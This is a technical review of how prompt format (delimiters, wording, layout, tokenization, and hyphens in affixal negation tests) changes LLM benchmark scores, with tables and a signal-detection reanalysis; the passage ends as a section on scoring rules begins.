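FormatSpread does not vary the delimiter between examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only this delimiter. They tested 30 delimiters (the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols) in the benchmark program that Biderman and colleagues maintain. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, and all the open models are instruction-tuned.

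| Model | Best delimiter | Worst delimiter | Line break | Hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (&) | 52.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (!) | 40.1 ($) | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 54.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing parenthesis) | 80.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 67.1 | 69.3 |

Among the three small models, the spread ranges from 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Separating examples with a hyphen instead of a line break lowered the scores of three of the models by 13 to 15 points. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 2 points and raised GPT-4o's by about 2.

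Su and colleagues say that the choice of delimiter can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results for the three small models support a weaker claim when all three get the same delimiter. Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five, while Llama-3.1-8B never leads. The line break, the most ordinary choice, is one of the five that put Gemma first, so an evaluator who used it would get a different winner from one who used almost any other delimiter.

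GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread is the largest in the table, but three delimiters account for most of it. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with the question mark, 48.9% with the colon and 61.0% with the exclamation mark, but between 65.1% and 78.6% with the other 27. How the researchers extracted its answers may also have contributed. They scored the open models by probabilities, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4o, so they took its answers from its written replies. The program's standard rule did not extract these answers correctly, so the researchers wrote their own. Their rule accepts a letter at the start of the reply or after a word such as "answer" or "choice". If a question mark between the examples led GPT-4o to reply in some other form, correct answers would have counted as wrong.

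Increasing the Llama model's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters did not consistently narrow the spread. It fell from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU and from 5.8 to 2.6 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but rose from 29.1 to 40.0 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. On Banking77, where a model sorts bank customers' messages by topic, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy could range from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. Adding more examples, up to ten, still left large gaps.

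One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to fine-tune a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on text with randomly varied delimiters. They report that this did not help, but there was little sensitivity to remove. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the model scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with every delimiter. Its scores varied less than those of any model in the table and were higher than Llama-3.1-8B's score with its best delimiter. Small models are therefore not always sensitive to the delimiter, and recent training can matter more than size.

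The other remedy was to add a line at the top of the prompt saying that the questions are "separated by" a given character. This raised the average score across delimiters for all three models tested on all three benchmarks, by 1.5 to 27.9 points. A higher average does not necessarily mean a smaller spread, although Su and colleagues describe the result as a gain in robustness. The next table gives the spread with and without the added line, calculated from their full results.

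| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

The spread shrank in five cases and grew in four. The line takes little effort to add and is worth including, but evaluators still have to choose the delimiter carefully.

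### Rewording the question

Studies of punctuation apply each format to the whole benchmark and report one score per format. Studies of wording usually use several versions of each question, take the best and worst result for each question, and average these across the benchmark. The resulting ranges look much wider, but they measure how much results vary on individual questions rather than how much the overall score varies.

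Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took real user requests and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people then checked and corrected. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's reply with one of its own and estimated the chance that the model's reply was better. On this measure, Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 32.2% with the original wording, 9.4% with the worst of the 11 wordings of each request, and 54.9% with the best.

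The 9.4% is what a user would get by choosing the worst wording for every request, and no single way of writing the requests would have produced it. Any inconsistency in the judge also widens the range, because the lowest of 11 noisy results is partly low by chance. The figure is still informative as a lower limit on the performance users get. Larger Llama-2 models did better on average, but their results varied at least as much from one wording to another.

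Bad wordings were hard to recognize in advance. Hardly any request had one wording that was the worst for all seven models, and even among the Llama models this happened for only 2% of requests. Cao and colleagues also could not identify the worst wording from the model's internal states or from how predictable the prompt was to the model. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports a partial exception for Llama-2-13B-chat, whose performance tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was further from the original prompt in vector form. Distant paraphrases may also have differed more in meaning, which would produce the same pattern.

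*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, August 2026) applies the same approach to benchmark questions. It tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Some rewordings only made the question more polite or put it in the passive voice. Others addressed the reader as a chef or a detective, swapped names, or broke the problem into a series of smaller questions. A second language model removed any version whose answer had changed.

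Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in all 20. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it would get all 20 versions of a problem right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). So a model could score in the nineties on every wording and still solve only 38.2% of the problems in all 20. Phi-4's mistakes probably cluster on certain problems, so its average across wordings may be below 90%, but the 38.2% alone isn't enough to determine this.

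Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend the most on wording, because strong models lose far more correct answers through rewording than they gain. Much of this imbalance follows from their high scores, since a model that scores 95% has only 5 points to gain and 95 to lose. Stronger models look less dependent on wording when measured by the share of their correct answers that survive every rewording. On GSM8K, Phi-4 keeps 41% of its correct answers, while Mistral-7B, which scores 48.4% with the original wording, keeps 6%.

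The rewordings may also not all have been equivalent. The list of changes includes removing content and adding ambiguity, and the researchers did not measure whether people agreed with the model that checked the rewordings. Replacing the models that wrote the rewordings, checked them and marked the answers moved the average loss by up to 11.9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the eight models by fragility.

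The kinds of rewording that reduced accuracy most were largely the same across the eight models. Casting the reader in a role and reordering paragraphs were among the most harmful. Cao and colleagues found that the bad wordings differ between models, but they compared individual sentences. A type of change can be harmful on average even if different examples of it cause errors in different models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) also reports differences between types of change, with older models less affected by synonyms in medical questions than by rearranged sentences.

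Rewording often makes little difference when researchers measure overall accuracy instead of the worst case. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing changed 8–23% of the answers but caused no detectable change in accuracy for any system, because about as many answers became wrong as became right. A benchmark average can completely hide these changes, which would matter to a doctor asking about one patient.

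*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about a user, shows similar stability for more recent models. On a set of only 50 cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet brought up memories from an unrelated part of the user's life 36% of the time before paraphrasing and 34% after, a difference of one case. Gemini 3 Pro did so 68% of the time before and 76% after, a difference of four cases.

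Sensitivity to wording also complicates tests for contamination, in which a model has seen the benchmark's questions in training. A common test is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls, on the theory that a model that has memorized them needs the exact words. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also often fail the original wording and pass a paraphrase, which memorization would not explain. Some of what looks like contamination may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

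When an evaluator compares the probabilities of whole answers, an option can lose because its phrasing is unusual. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes writing several paraphrases of each option and scoring the option by its most probable paraphrase. In open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this narrowed the gap between scores on the English and Spanish versions of the same benchmarks, usually by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one.

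### Lists, tables and prose

Layout also includes whether the prompt presents facts as a bulleted list, a table or a paragraph. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) invented a world of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Five models answered questions about this world from the same facts in four layouts: plain lines, a table, prose, and Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols.

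Layout made no difference in texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, because every model answered nearly every question correctly. At the 128,000-token level, Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right fact 38.3% of the time in plain lines and 82–87% of the time in the other layouts. The plain version was the shortest of the four, so length alone can't explain this. For Claude Sonnet 5 at the 512,000-token level, plain lines scored highest, at 86.7%, and Markdown and prose tied for last at 66.7%. Three quarters of its wrong answers in Markdown were statements that there was not enough information. Each percentage comes from only 20 questions, asked three times, so small differences mean little, but Haiku's 48-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

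Eliav also asked the models to write an essay while following up to 160 rules at once. Changing the layout of the rules usually changed a model's score for following them by no more than 2 or 3 points. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored about 18 points lower when 40 rules were in prose than when they were in plain lines, often because it replied with notes about checking the rules instead of an essay.

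### What the explanations establish

Researchers have looked inside models to find out why a prompt's form affects benchmark scores. They have found that form clearly changes a model's internal activity, but it is harder to show that these changes cause the differences in score.

Sclar and colleagues found that a classifier can recognize a prompt's format from a model's internal state. They then reduced that state to the two directions in which it varies most and measured how well the classifier could still recognize the format. Tasks on which it did better tended to have a larger spread in scores across formats, with a correlation of 0.424 overall and 0.555 with five examples. The classifier's performance can therefore account for about 18% and 31% of the variation in spread, respectively (the squares of the correlations).

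Su and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's attention to earlier parts of the prompt. In their task, the prompt lists keys and values, as in a dictionary, and the model has to look up one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the delimiter. The score they computed for the correct key, relative to the other keys, was 25% higher with line breaks between the entries than with spaces, a statistically significant difference.

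They call this an attention score, but they calculated it by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. It therefore shows how much the answer depends on the key. A model that looks up the right entry has to depend on the right key, so the result adds little to the finding that the model does better with line breaks. It also covers only one model, one task and two delimiters. A stronger test would be to increase attention to the correct key while leaving the spaces in place, and check whether accuracy recovers. Yu and Ananiadou came closer to such a test in their work on few-shot examples, where they disabled particular attention heads and found that accuracy fell.

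Some delimiters may also do badly because they are ambiguous. *Think in Sentences* (2026), which studies markers placed between sentences, suggests that ordinary words and punctuation work less well because the model has to distinguish markers from the text itself. That would fit the poor results for the question mark, which could easily belong to the question beside it. It does not explain why the exclamation mark worked so well for the open models.

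Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, compared different kinds of prompts on older models. They altered words in the input sentence and measured sensitivity as the share of predictions that differed from the most common one. If eight of 11 predictions agree, the sensitivity is 1 − 8/11 = 0.27. Prompts with lower sensitivity tended to have higher accuracy (correlation −0.88). The correlation weakened to −0.55 when the models always gave their most probable answer instead of choosing at random among likely ones.

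To explain the differences, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych calculated how strongly each token influenced the output. Sensitivity was lower when the instructions had more influence relative to the input sentence (a correlation of −0.76), which makes sense because changing words that have little influence should change few answers. But answers to an easy question could also be both stable and correct without one causing the other.

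The most detailed account comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They break a model's output into the effects of combinations of words. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, although neither word does alone. For two words, the joint effect is

*I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)*

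where *v* is the model's score for the correct answer when it can see only the words in parentheses and the researchers have masked the others. Larger combinations follow the same pattern.

The researchers measured the joint effects of word combinations in 50 open models, using five templates that differed in details such as casing and separators. On a question asking which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched a model from the right option to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the experiments, combinations of many words were much less stable than combinations of a few.

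Qin and colleagues support the method by proving that the effects always add up to the model's output. This is true of any function of the words, because each effect is defined as whatever the smaller combinations leave unexplained, so the proof does not show that the model computes its answer this way. The largest 3–5% of the effects reproduce the output almost exactly, which is better evidence because it shows that the description is at least compact.

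The effects are calculated from the output, so some of them must change whenever the output does. They describe the change in more detail but are not an independent cause of it. In the cases the researchers examined closely, 60–80% of the important effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so this instability alone is not enough to change an answer.

By this measure, larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. Adding examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually reduced it most. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive. The finding about size is compatible with Su and colleagues' mixed results for the two Llama models, because a model's word combinations can become more stable while its accuracy still depends on the delimiter.

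A prompt can raise benchmark scores without making the task clearer. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts about unrelated matters, with task-related vocabulary forbidden, and then repeatedly kept and varied the highest-scoring ones. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks with these prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts from a program that optimizes task descriptions and 60.1% with the best of seven standard prompting methods. On GPQA, strings of mostly meaningless characters did as well as readable prompts if they kept a few words about the answer's format.

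The prompts were chosen by search, and the best of dozens of candidates will look good partly because of selection, although the final scores came from questions not used in the search. The prompts also transferred poorly. OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on GSM8K with a prompt found for it on medical questions, compared with 89.7% with a prompt found for GSM8K itself. Batorski and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. The prompts may work partly by controlling the form of the answer, since one that suits multiple-choice questions could easily ruin replies that need to end in a number.

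## A hyphen in negation detection

Adding a hyphen inside a word changes how the tokenizer splits it. Truong and colleagues added hyphens in a test of affixal negation, in which a prefix or suffix makes a word negative, as in "unintended" or "effortless". They suspected that models miss such negations because tokenizers split the words in the wrong places. One model gained 19 points with the hyphen, which could mean that it recognized negation better or only that it became more likely to call any word negative.

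### The words and the question

The words come from a dictionary of affixal negations that van Son, van Miltenburg and Morante published in 2016. It pairs 2,089 negated words with 2,055 counterparts, such as "unintended" with "intended". The totals differ because some words have more than one opposite. For example, "intrusive" has both "unintrusive" and "extrusive".

The model has to say whether each word contains negation. The few-shot prompt defines this as having a negated meaning, usually because of a prefix such as "un" or a suffix such as "less". It also gives two solved examples, each with a reason. "Decentralize" counts as negated because "de" has been added to "centralize", while "deserve" does not because it starts with "de" by coincidence. Any difference between the zero-shot and few-shot scores therefore combines the effects of the definition, the examples and the reasons.

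The definition matters because researchers disagree about what negation is. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025), a benchmark of negation in whole sentences, lists "unhappy" as a typical negation by prefix. But it scores "She is unhappy" as a contradiction of "She is happy", not as its negation, because words like "unhappy" don't strictly reverse whether a sentence is true (a person can be neither happy nor unhappy).

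Truong and colleagues' dictionary defines negation much more broadly, and includes "detach", "downstairs" and "underpay". With the few-shot prompt, GPT-4 made 235 errors. About 55% of them involved words like these, whose affixes reverse an action, reverse a direction or express insufficiency. Only 17% involved ordinary negations such as "immortal", and another 8% were words with a positive sense, such as "fearless". About 11%, or 25 words, were mistakes in the dictionary, which labels "uncle", "intense" and "increment" as negated, so GPT-4's correct answers were counted as errors.

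### Where tokenizers cut the prefix

Truong and colleagues sort each tokenizer's splits of negated words into three categories. A split is correct if the negative affix is its own token, under-segmented if the affix is inside a longer token, and over-segmented if the affix is broken up. The earlier splits of "anticlinal" include all three. The last column gives the share of the dictionary's negated words that each tokenizer split correctly.

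| Model | Tokens for "anticlinal" | Category | Correct cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | anti, clin, al | Correct | 52% |
| Flan-T5 | anti, clin, al | Correct | 75% |
| GPT-4 | antic, l, inal | Under-segmented | 67% |
| LLaMA-2 | ant, ic, l, inal | Over-segmented | 66% |

BERT's tokenizer gets this word right but does worst overall, so a single example is weak evidence of a tokenizer's quality. Most failures are under-segmentation, where one token joins the prefix to letters from the stem. The "il" of "illogical" tends to end up in the token "ill", the "ir" of "irregular" in "irre", and the "a" of "asymmetric" in "as".

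Writing "unintended" as "un-intended" marks a boundary after the prefix, so the tokenizer is less likely to merge the prefix with the letters that follow. With the hyphen, the share of correct splits rose to 93% for GPT-4, 97% for Flan-T5 and 98% for LLaMA-2.

### Three prompts, three winners

The researchers tested GPT-4, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, and Flan-T5-xxl, a Google model with about 11 billion parameters. All three date from 2022 or 2023. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the negated words only.

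| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot with hyphen | Gain from hyphen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.3 | 89.0 | 91.6 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 70.7 | 76.7 | 95.6 | 18.9 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 86.7 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 9.3 |

Flan-T5 comes first with the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 with the few-shot prompt and LLaMA-2 with the hyphen. The order of the models reverses between the last two prompts, giving a rank correlation of −1. With the hyphen, LLaMA-2 leads Flan-T5 by only 0.8 points, or about 17 words, which could easily be chance, but its 4-point lead over GPT-4 is too large to be easily explained by chance.

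The paper reports larger gains of 13.3 points for GPT-4 and 24.9 for LLaMA-2. Both are gains of the hyphenated few-shot prompt over the zero-shot prompt, so they include the effect of the definition and examples, which accounts for most of GPT-4's gain. Flan-T5's reported gain of 8.1 points slightly understates the effect of the hyphen, because the few-shot prompt alone had lowered its score.

### The missing control

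Truong and colleagues take the rise in both correct splits and accuracy as a sign that the two are linked. The hyphen may help the model detect the negation, but they report hyphenated results only for negated words, so a model that answered "True" to every hyphenated word would score 100%.

The team's word list, published as *affixal negation* on the website Hugging Face, shows how the gap arose. It has a column for hyphenated forms. Among the first 100 words, all 47 labeled as negated have a hyphenated form and none of the other 53 do, so in this list the hyphen reveals which words are negated.

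A person could use that clue too. The hyphen appears exactly where the dictionary marks a negative affix, so the reader can see which letters to treat as a separate part of the word. "Un-intended" and "unintended" mean the same thing, but the hyphen adds information, so they are not strictly equivalent.

The clue would help most where the dictionary's labels are debatable or wrong. "Uncle" would become "un-cle", and a model that had correctly answered "False" might now answer "True" and be scored as correct. GPT-4's gain from the hyphen is about 54 words, and the 25 or so mislabeled words that it originally answered correctly could account for nearly half of that gain.

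Some hyphens also fall in odd places. The list contains "de-secrated", although "secrated" is not a word, and "fear-lessly", which leaves the suffix "less" attached to "ly". A model that improves on words like these might be responding to the hyphen more than to a meaningful division of the word.

Testing whether the hyphen made models answer "True" too often would have required hyphenating the half of the dictionary without negating prefixes as well. Words from the list such as "over-achievement" and "photo-synthetic" would test whether any hyphen has this effect. "In-spiring" and "de-sirous" would be a harder test, because the letters before the hyphen look like negative prefixes but do not negate anything.

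### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Psychologists separate good recognition from a readiness to say yes by comparing hits with false alarms, a standard method they developed for experiments such as listening for a faint tone. In negation detection, a "True" answer is a hit if the word is negated and a false alarm if it isn't. A greater readiness to answer "True" raises both rates, while better recognition can raise the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate.

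The usual model assumes that every word produces some amount of evidence for negation, and that the model answers "True" when the evidence passes a cutoff. The evidence varies from word to word along a bell curve. Negated words have one curve and the other words have another, centered lower, and the simplest version assumes that both curves are equally wide. The distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

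*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Lowering the cutoff raises *z(H)* and *z(F)* by the same amount, so *d′* stays the same. *d′* rises only if the two curves move apart, meaning the model has become better at distinguishing the two kinds of words.

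Truong and colleagues report accuracy on both kinds of words for the two prompts without hyphens, so their figures are enough to calculate *d′* for those prompts.

| Model | False alarms, zero-shot | False alarms, few-shot | *d′*, zero-shot | *d′*, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.29 | 3.97 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 23.0% | 6.2% | 1.28 | 2.27 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.09 | 3.52 |

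All three models distinguished the words better when given the definition and examples. Flan-T5 improved even though its hit rate fell by 1.2 points, because its false alarms also fell. GPT-4 distinguished the words best with either prompt, so Flan-T5's first place in the zero-shot test came partly from a stronger tendency to answer "True".

For the hyphenated prompt, the hit rates are known but the false-alarm rates are not. It is still possible to work out how high the false-alarm rate could go before the hyphen's benefit disappeared. For LLaMA-2:

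1. With the few-shot prompt, *z*(0.767) = 0.73 and *z*(0.062) = −1.54, so *d′* = 2.27.
2. With the hyphen, the hit rate of 0.956 gives *z(H)* = 1.71.
3. *d′* would still be 2.27 if *z(F)* were 1.71 − 2.27 = −0.56.
4. That corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 29%.

The hyphen improved LLaMA-2's ability to tell negated words from non-negated ones only if the model would have labeled fewer than 29% of hyphenated non-negated words negative. Above that rate, the hyphen made it worse at this, despite the 18.9-point gain. The same calculation gives limits of about 0.5% for GPT-4 and 2.9% for Flan-T5.

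These limits make LLaMA-2's improvement much more secure than the other two. Its false alarms would have to rise from about 127 words to about 590 to cancel the gain, while GPT-4's would only have to rise from about six words to ten.

These limits assume two bell curves of equal width, and they are least reliable for GPT-4, where a handful of words can noticeably shift *d′*. Measured by overall accuracy instead, the hyphen would do harm only if false alarms exceeded about 3% for GPT-4, 10% for Flan-T5 and 25% for LLaMA-2. These limits are much higher than the *d′* limits for GPT-4 and Flan-T5, but similar for LLaMA-2.

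### Invented words

Another experiment in the same paper nearly supplies the missing false-alarm rates. Truong and colleagues attached 40 negative and 40 non-negative affixes to each of 11 invented words, such as "roagly" and "vibble". This produced 440 hyphenated words like "dis-roagly" and 440 like "auto-roagly". They used the few-shot prompt and added a note explaining what an invented word is.

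| Model | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.4% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 57.5% | 0.9% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 62.7% | 3.6% |

None of the models answers "True" whenever there is a hyphen. If these false-alarm rates also held for real words, LLaMA-2 would be far below its limit of 29%, and its improvement would be real. Flan-T5 would be slightly above its limit of 2.9%, so its gain of 9.3 points would come from answering "True" more often. GPT-4 had no false alarms in 440 words, but that could happen by chance even if its actual rate were as high as 0.7%, which is above its limit of 0.5%.

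The false alarm rates could be higher with real words, however, because a model that rarely answers "True" will have few false alarms as well as few hits. All three models had many fewer hits on the invented words than on real hyphenated words. LLaMA-2, for example, found 57.5% of the invented negations and 95.6% of the real ones. Most misses involved affixes whose meaning depends on the word, such as "a-", "para-" and "re-", and an invented word provides no clue to that meaning.

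The non-negative affixes, which included "auto-", "hydro-" and "-ful", were also easy to recognize because they look nothing like "un-" or "in-". A model could correctly reject "auto-roagly" as a negation and still mistake "in-spiring" for one. Because the researchers did not test the invented words without hyphens, the experiment can't show whether the hyphen changed the answers.

With the hyphen, LLaMA-2 probably became better at detecting negation, since its false alarms would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. The published results don't show whether GPT-4 and Flan-T5 also improved.

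### The cut or the hyphen?

Even if the improvement is real, better tokenization may not be the cause. The hyphen changes the tokens, but it also marks off the prefix, as hyphens often do in ordinary writing. Truong and colleagues' results are mixed. The hyphen improved both tokenization and accuracy, and models tended to have more correct splits among the words they got right. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant correlation between tokenization and accuracy on the negated words, and they conclude that correct tokenization is "not essential" for recognizing negation.

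These findings can all be true, because they come from different comparisons. The correlation compares different words in their normal spelling. "Irregular" is a common word, so a model can learn from its training text that it is negative even if the tokenizer always cuts it badly. A rare word might be cut perfectly and still be unfamiliar, and such differences between words can hide an effect of the cut. The hyphen test removes these differences by comparing two spellings of the same words, but adding a hyphen changes both the cut and the punctuation.

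The size of the gains is also inconclusive. Correct cuts rose more for GPT-4 than for Flan-T5 (26 points versus 22), but accuracy rose less (2.6 points versus 9.3). GPT-4 had less room to improve, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The researchers also trained smaller models on 80% of the dictionary with its labels. The results suggest that a model does not need its tokenizer to split negated words correctly once it has learned the words or the pattern. BERT scored 94.0% on the negated words, although its tokenizer split only about half of them correctly. ALBERT's tokenizer split about three quarters correctly, and the model scored 93.3%. These scores show what the models can learn with training, not how they would perform if they were only prompted.

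A token that looks like a negative affix isn't enough to make a model treat a word as negative either. Truong and colleagues collected 330 words that start or end with a token identical to a negative affix but have no negative meaning. Flan-T5 classified 95.8% of them correctly, so it must have also used the rest of the word. Most of its 14 or so errors were words such as "unidirectional", where the tokenizer had split "uni" after "un", and that split probably caused the mistakes.

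In an older experiment, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2020, *DagoBERT*) hid the prefixes of rare words in sentences from Reddit and had BERT guess them. They compared splitting the words after the prefix with and without a hyphen. BERT's tokenizer turns "unallowed" into "una", "llo" and "wed", but it turns "un-allowed" into "un", "-" and "allowed". For the split without a hyphen, the researchers supplied "un" and "allowed" directly as tokens.

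The guesses were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right prefix is BERT's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. BERT scored 0.272 with the hyphen and 0.226 with the same two tokens but no hyphen, so the hyphen helped beyond splitting the word into those tokens. Random guessing scored 0.065. BERT has different tokens for the start and the middle of a word, so without the hyphen, "un" and "allowed" look like two separate words. The hyphen may have shown that they belonged together.

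Guessing a hidden prefix differs from deciding whether a visible one is negative, and BERT is much older than the models in Truong and colleagues' study. Still, the result makes it risky to attribute the whole 18.9-point gain to the cut.

### Changing the cut without changing the text

Later researchers have changed only how the text is split into tokens. Most tokenizers always split a given text in the same way, but their vocabularies allow many other splits. For example, " cat" can be one token, or a space followed by "c" and "at". With an open model, an evaluator can supply any of these token sequences directly without changing the text.

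Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this on 20 English benchmarks, first with random splits and then with splits into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages on six benchmarks. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model lost.

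| Study | Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 7% | 9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 21% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 38% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 21% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 11% | 16% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 41% |

The models coped surprisingly well with sequences they had almost never seen in training, but their scores dropped enough to change a ranking. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-2 led Llama-3.1 by 77.0% to 76.2% with normal tokens but trailed it by 39.6% to 62.1% with random splits.

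Llama-3.1 lost about twice as much in the multilingual study as in the English one. The benchmarks differ, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found that finer splits changed English scores less than scores in other languages. English text makes up a large share of the training data, and tokenizers usually divide it into fewer pieces. Training a model on varied splits made it more robust, and training on English alone helped with other languages too.

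Some unusual splits improved performance. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into single characters raised accuracy at describing what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. A split that suits the task can therefore help a lot without added punctuation, which makes it more plausible that splitting after "un" helped LLaMA-2, though neither study tested negation in this way.

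Zheng and colleagues traced the robustness to instruction tuning, the stage of training where a model learns to respond to requests. When given text split into characters, models without this tuning often replied with misspelled nonsense. The researchers propose that both kinds of model treat the strange tokens as spelling mistakes, but a model trained only to continue text also continues the mistakes. All three models in the hyphen test were instruction-tuned, so an untuned model might respond to the hyphen differently.

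Work on Arabic also casts doubt on the idea that tokens need to match the meaningful parts of words. Arabic forms many words by fitting a root into a pattern, so that the root *k-t-b*, "write", becomes *maktub*, "written". *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could build words this way from real and invented roots. GPT-4's tokenizer cut Arabic words into more than three pieces on average, and only 23% of its cuts fell between meaningful parts, yet GPT-4 had the second-highest score. Fanar, an Arabic model whose tokenizer was designed to follow word parts, did badly on invented roots. The models differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer, but it does show that cutting words between their meaningful parts is neither necessary nor sufficient for this task.

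### Affixal negation in newer models

The most recent evidence on affixal negation comes from *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, in which Tan and Blanco (2026) tested two small Llama 3.2 models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when the negation was an affix, 60.5% when it was a single word such as "not", and 67.5% when it was a phrase such as "no longer". For the 1-billion-parameter model, the scores were 48.0%, 48.9% and 50.7%. Both models scored lowest on affixal negation, but the questions differ between groups, which may explain some of the gap.

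Tan and Blanco then trained the models further on Wikipedia text, to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. Training on affixal negations usually helped most on CondaQA, even when each type of negation had equal numbers of examples and distinct negations. RoBERTa, an older model, rose from 54.1% to 68.0%. But it also rose to 63.9% after training on a general sentence-prediction task with no negation in it, so less than a third of its gain was specific to training on negation. The smaller Llama model gained only 1.5 points, and the larger one's 0.7-point gain was not statistically significant.

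Prompt wording still affects how well models handle negation. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried prompts that warn the model about negation or assign it a persona. These prompts raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17% and accuracy on misleading negations by up to 25.14% compared with the strongest alternatives. Rearranging the parts of a prompt without changing its meaning made the results unstable.

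Nobody seems to have repeated the hyphen test, either on newer models or with hyphens in the non-negated words. A repeat on an open model could include both halves of the dictionary and compare three versions of each word: the normal spelling with normal tokens, the normal spelling with a forced token break after the prefix, and the hyphenated spelling. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the break, and comparing the last two would measure what the hyphen adds.

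## How the scoring rule creates or hides differences

When a score falls under a new prompt, the model may have changed its answers, or it may have given the same answers in a format that the scoring rule does not accept. The percentage correct does not distinguish between the two. Changed answers show that the model is sensitive to the prompt, but if only the format changed, the evaluator can often recover the answers by fixing the scoring rule, without running the model again.

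### One reply under four scoring rules

Suppose a model receives this invented question in a prompt that ends with "Answer:".

```
A tank is three-eighths full. How full is it after someone adds another eighth of a tank?
A. 1/4
B. 1/2
C. 5/8
D. 3/4
```

The model writes: "Adding the two amounts gives four eighths, so the tank is `\boxed{0.5}` full." The `\boxed` command in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, draws a frame around the final answer. The reply is correct, but two of the four common scoring rules would mark it wrong.

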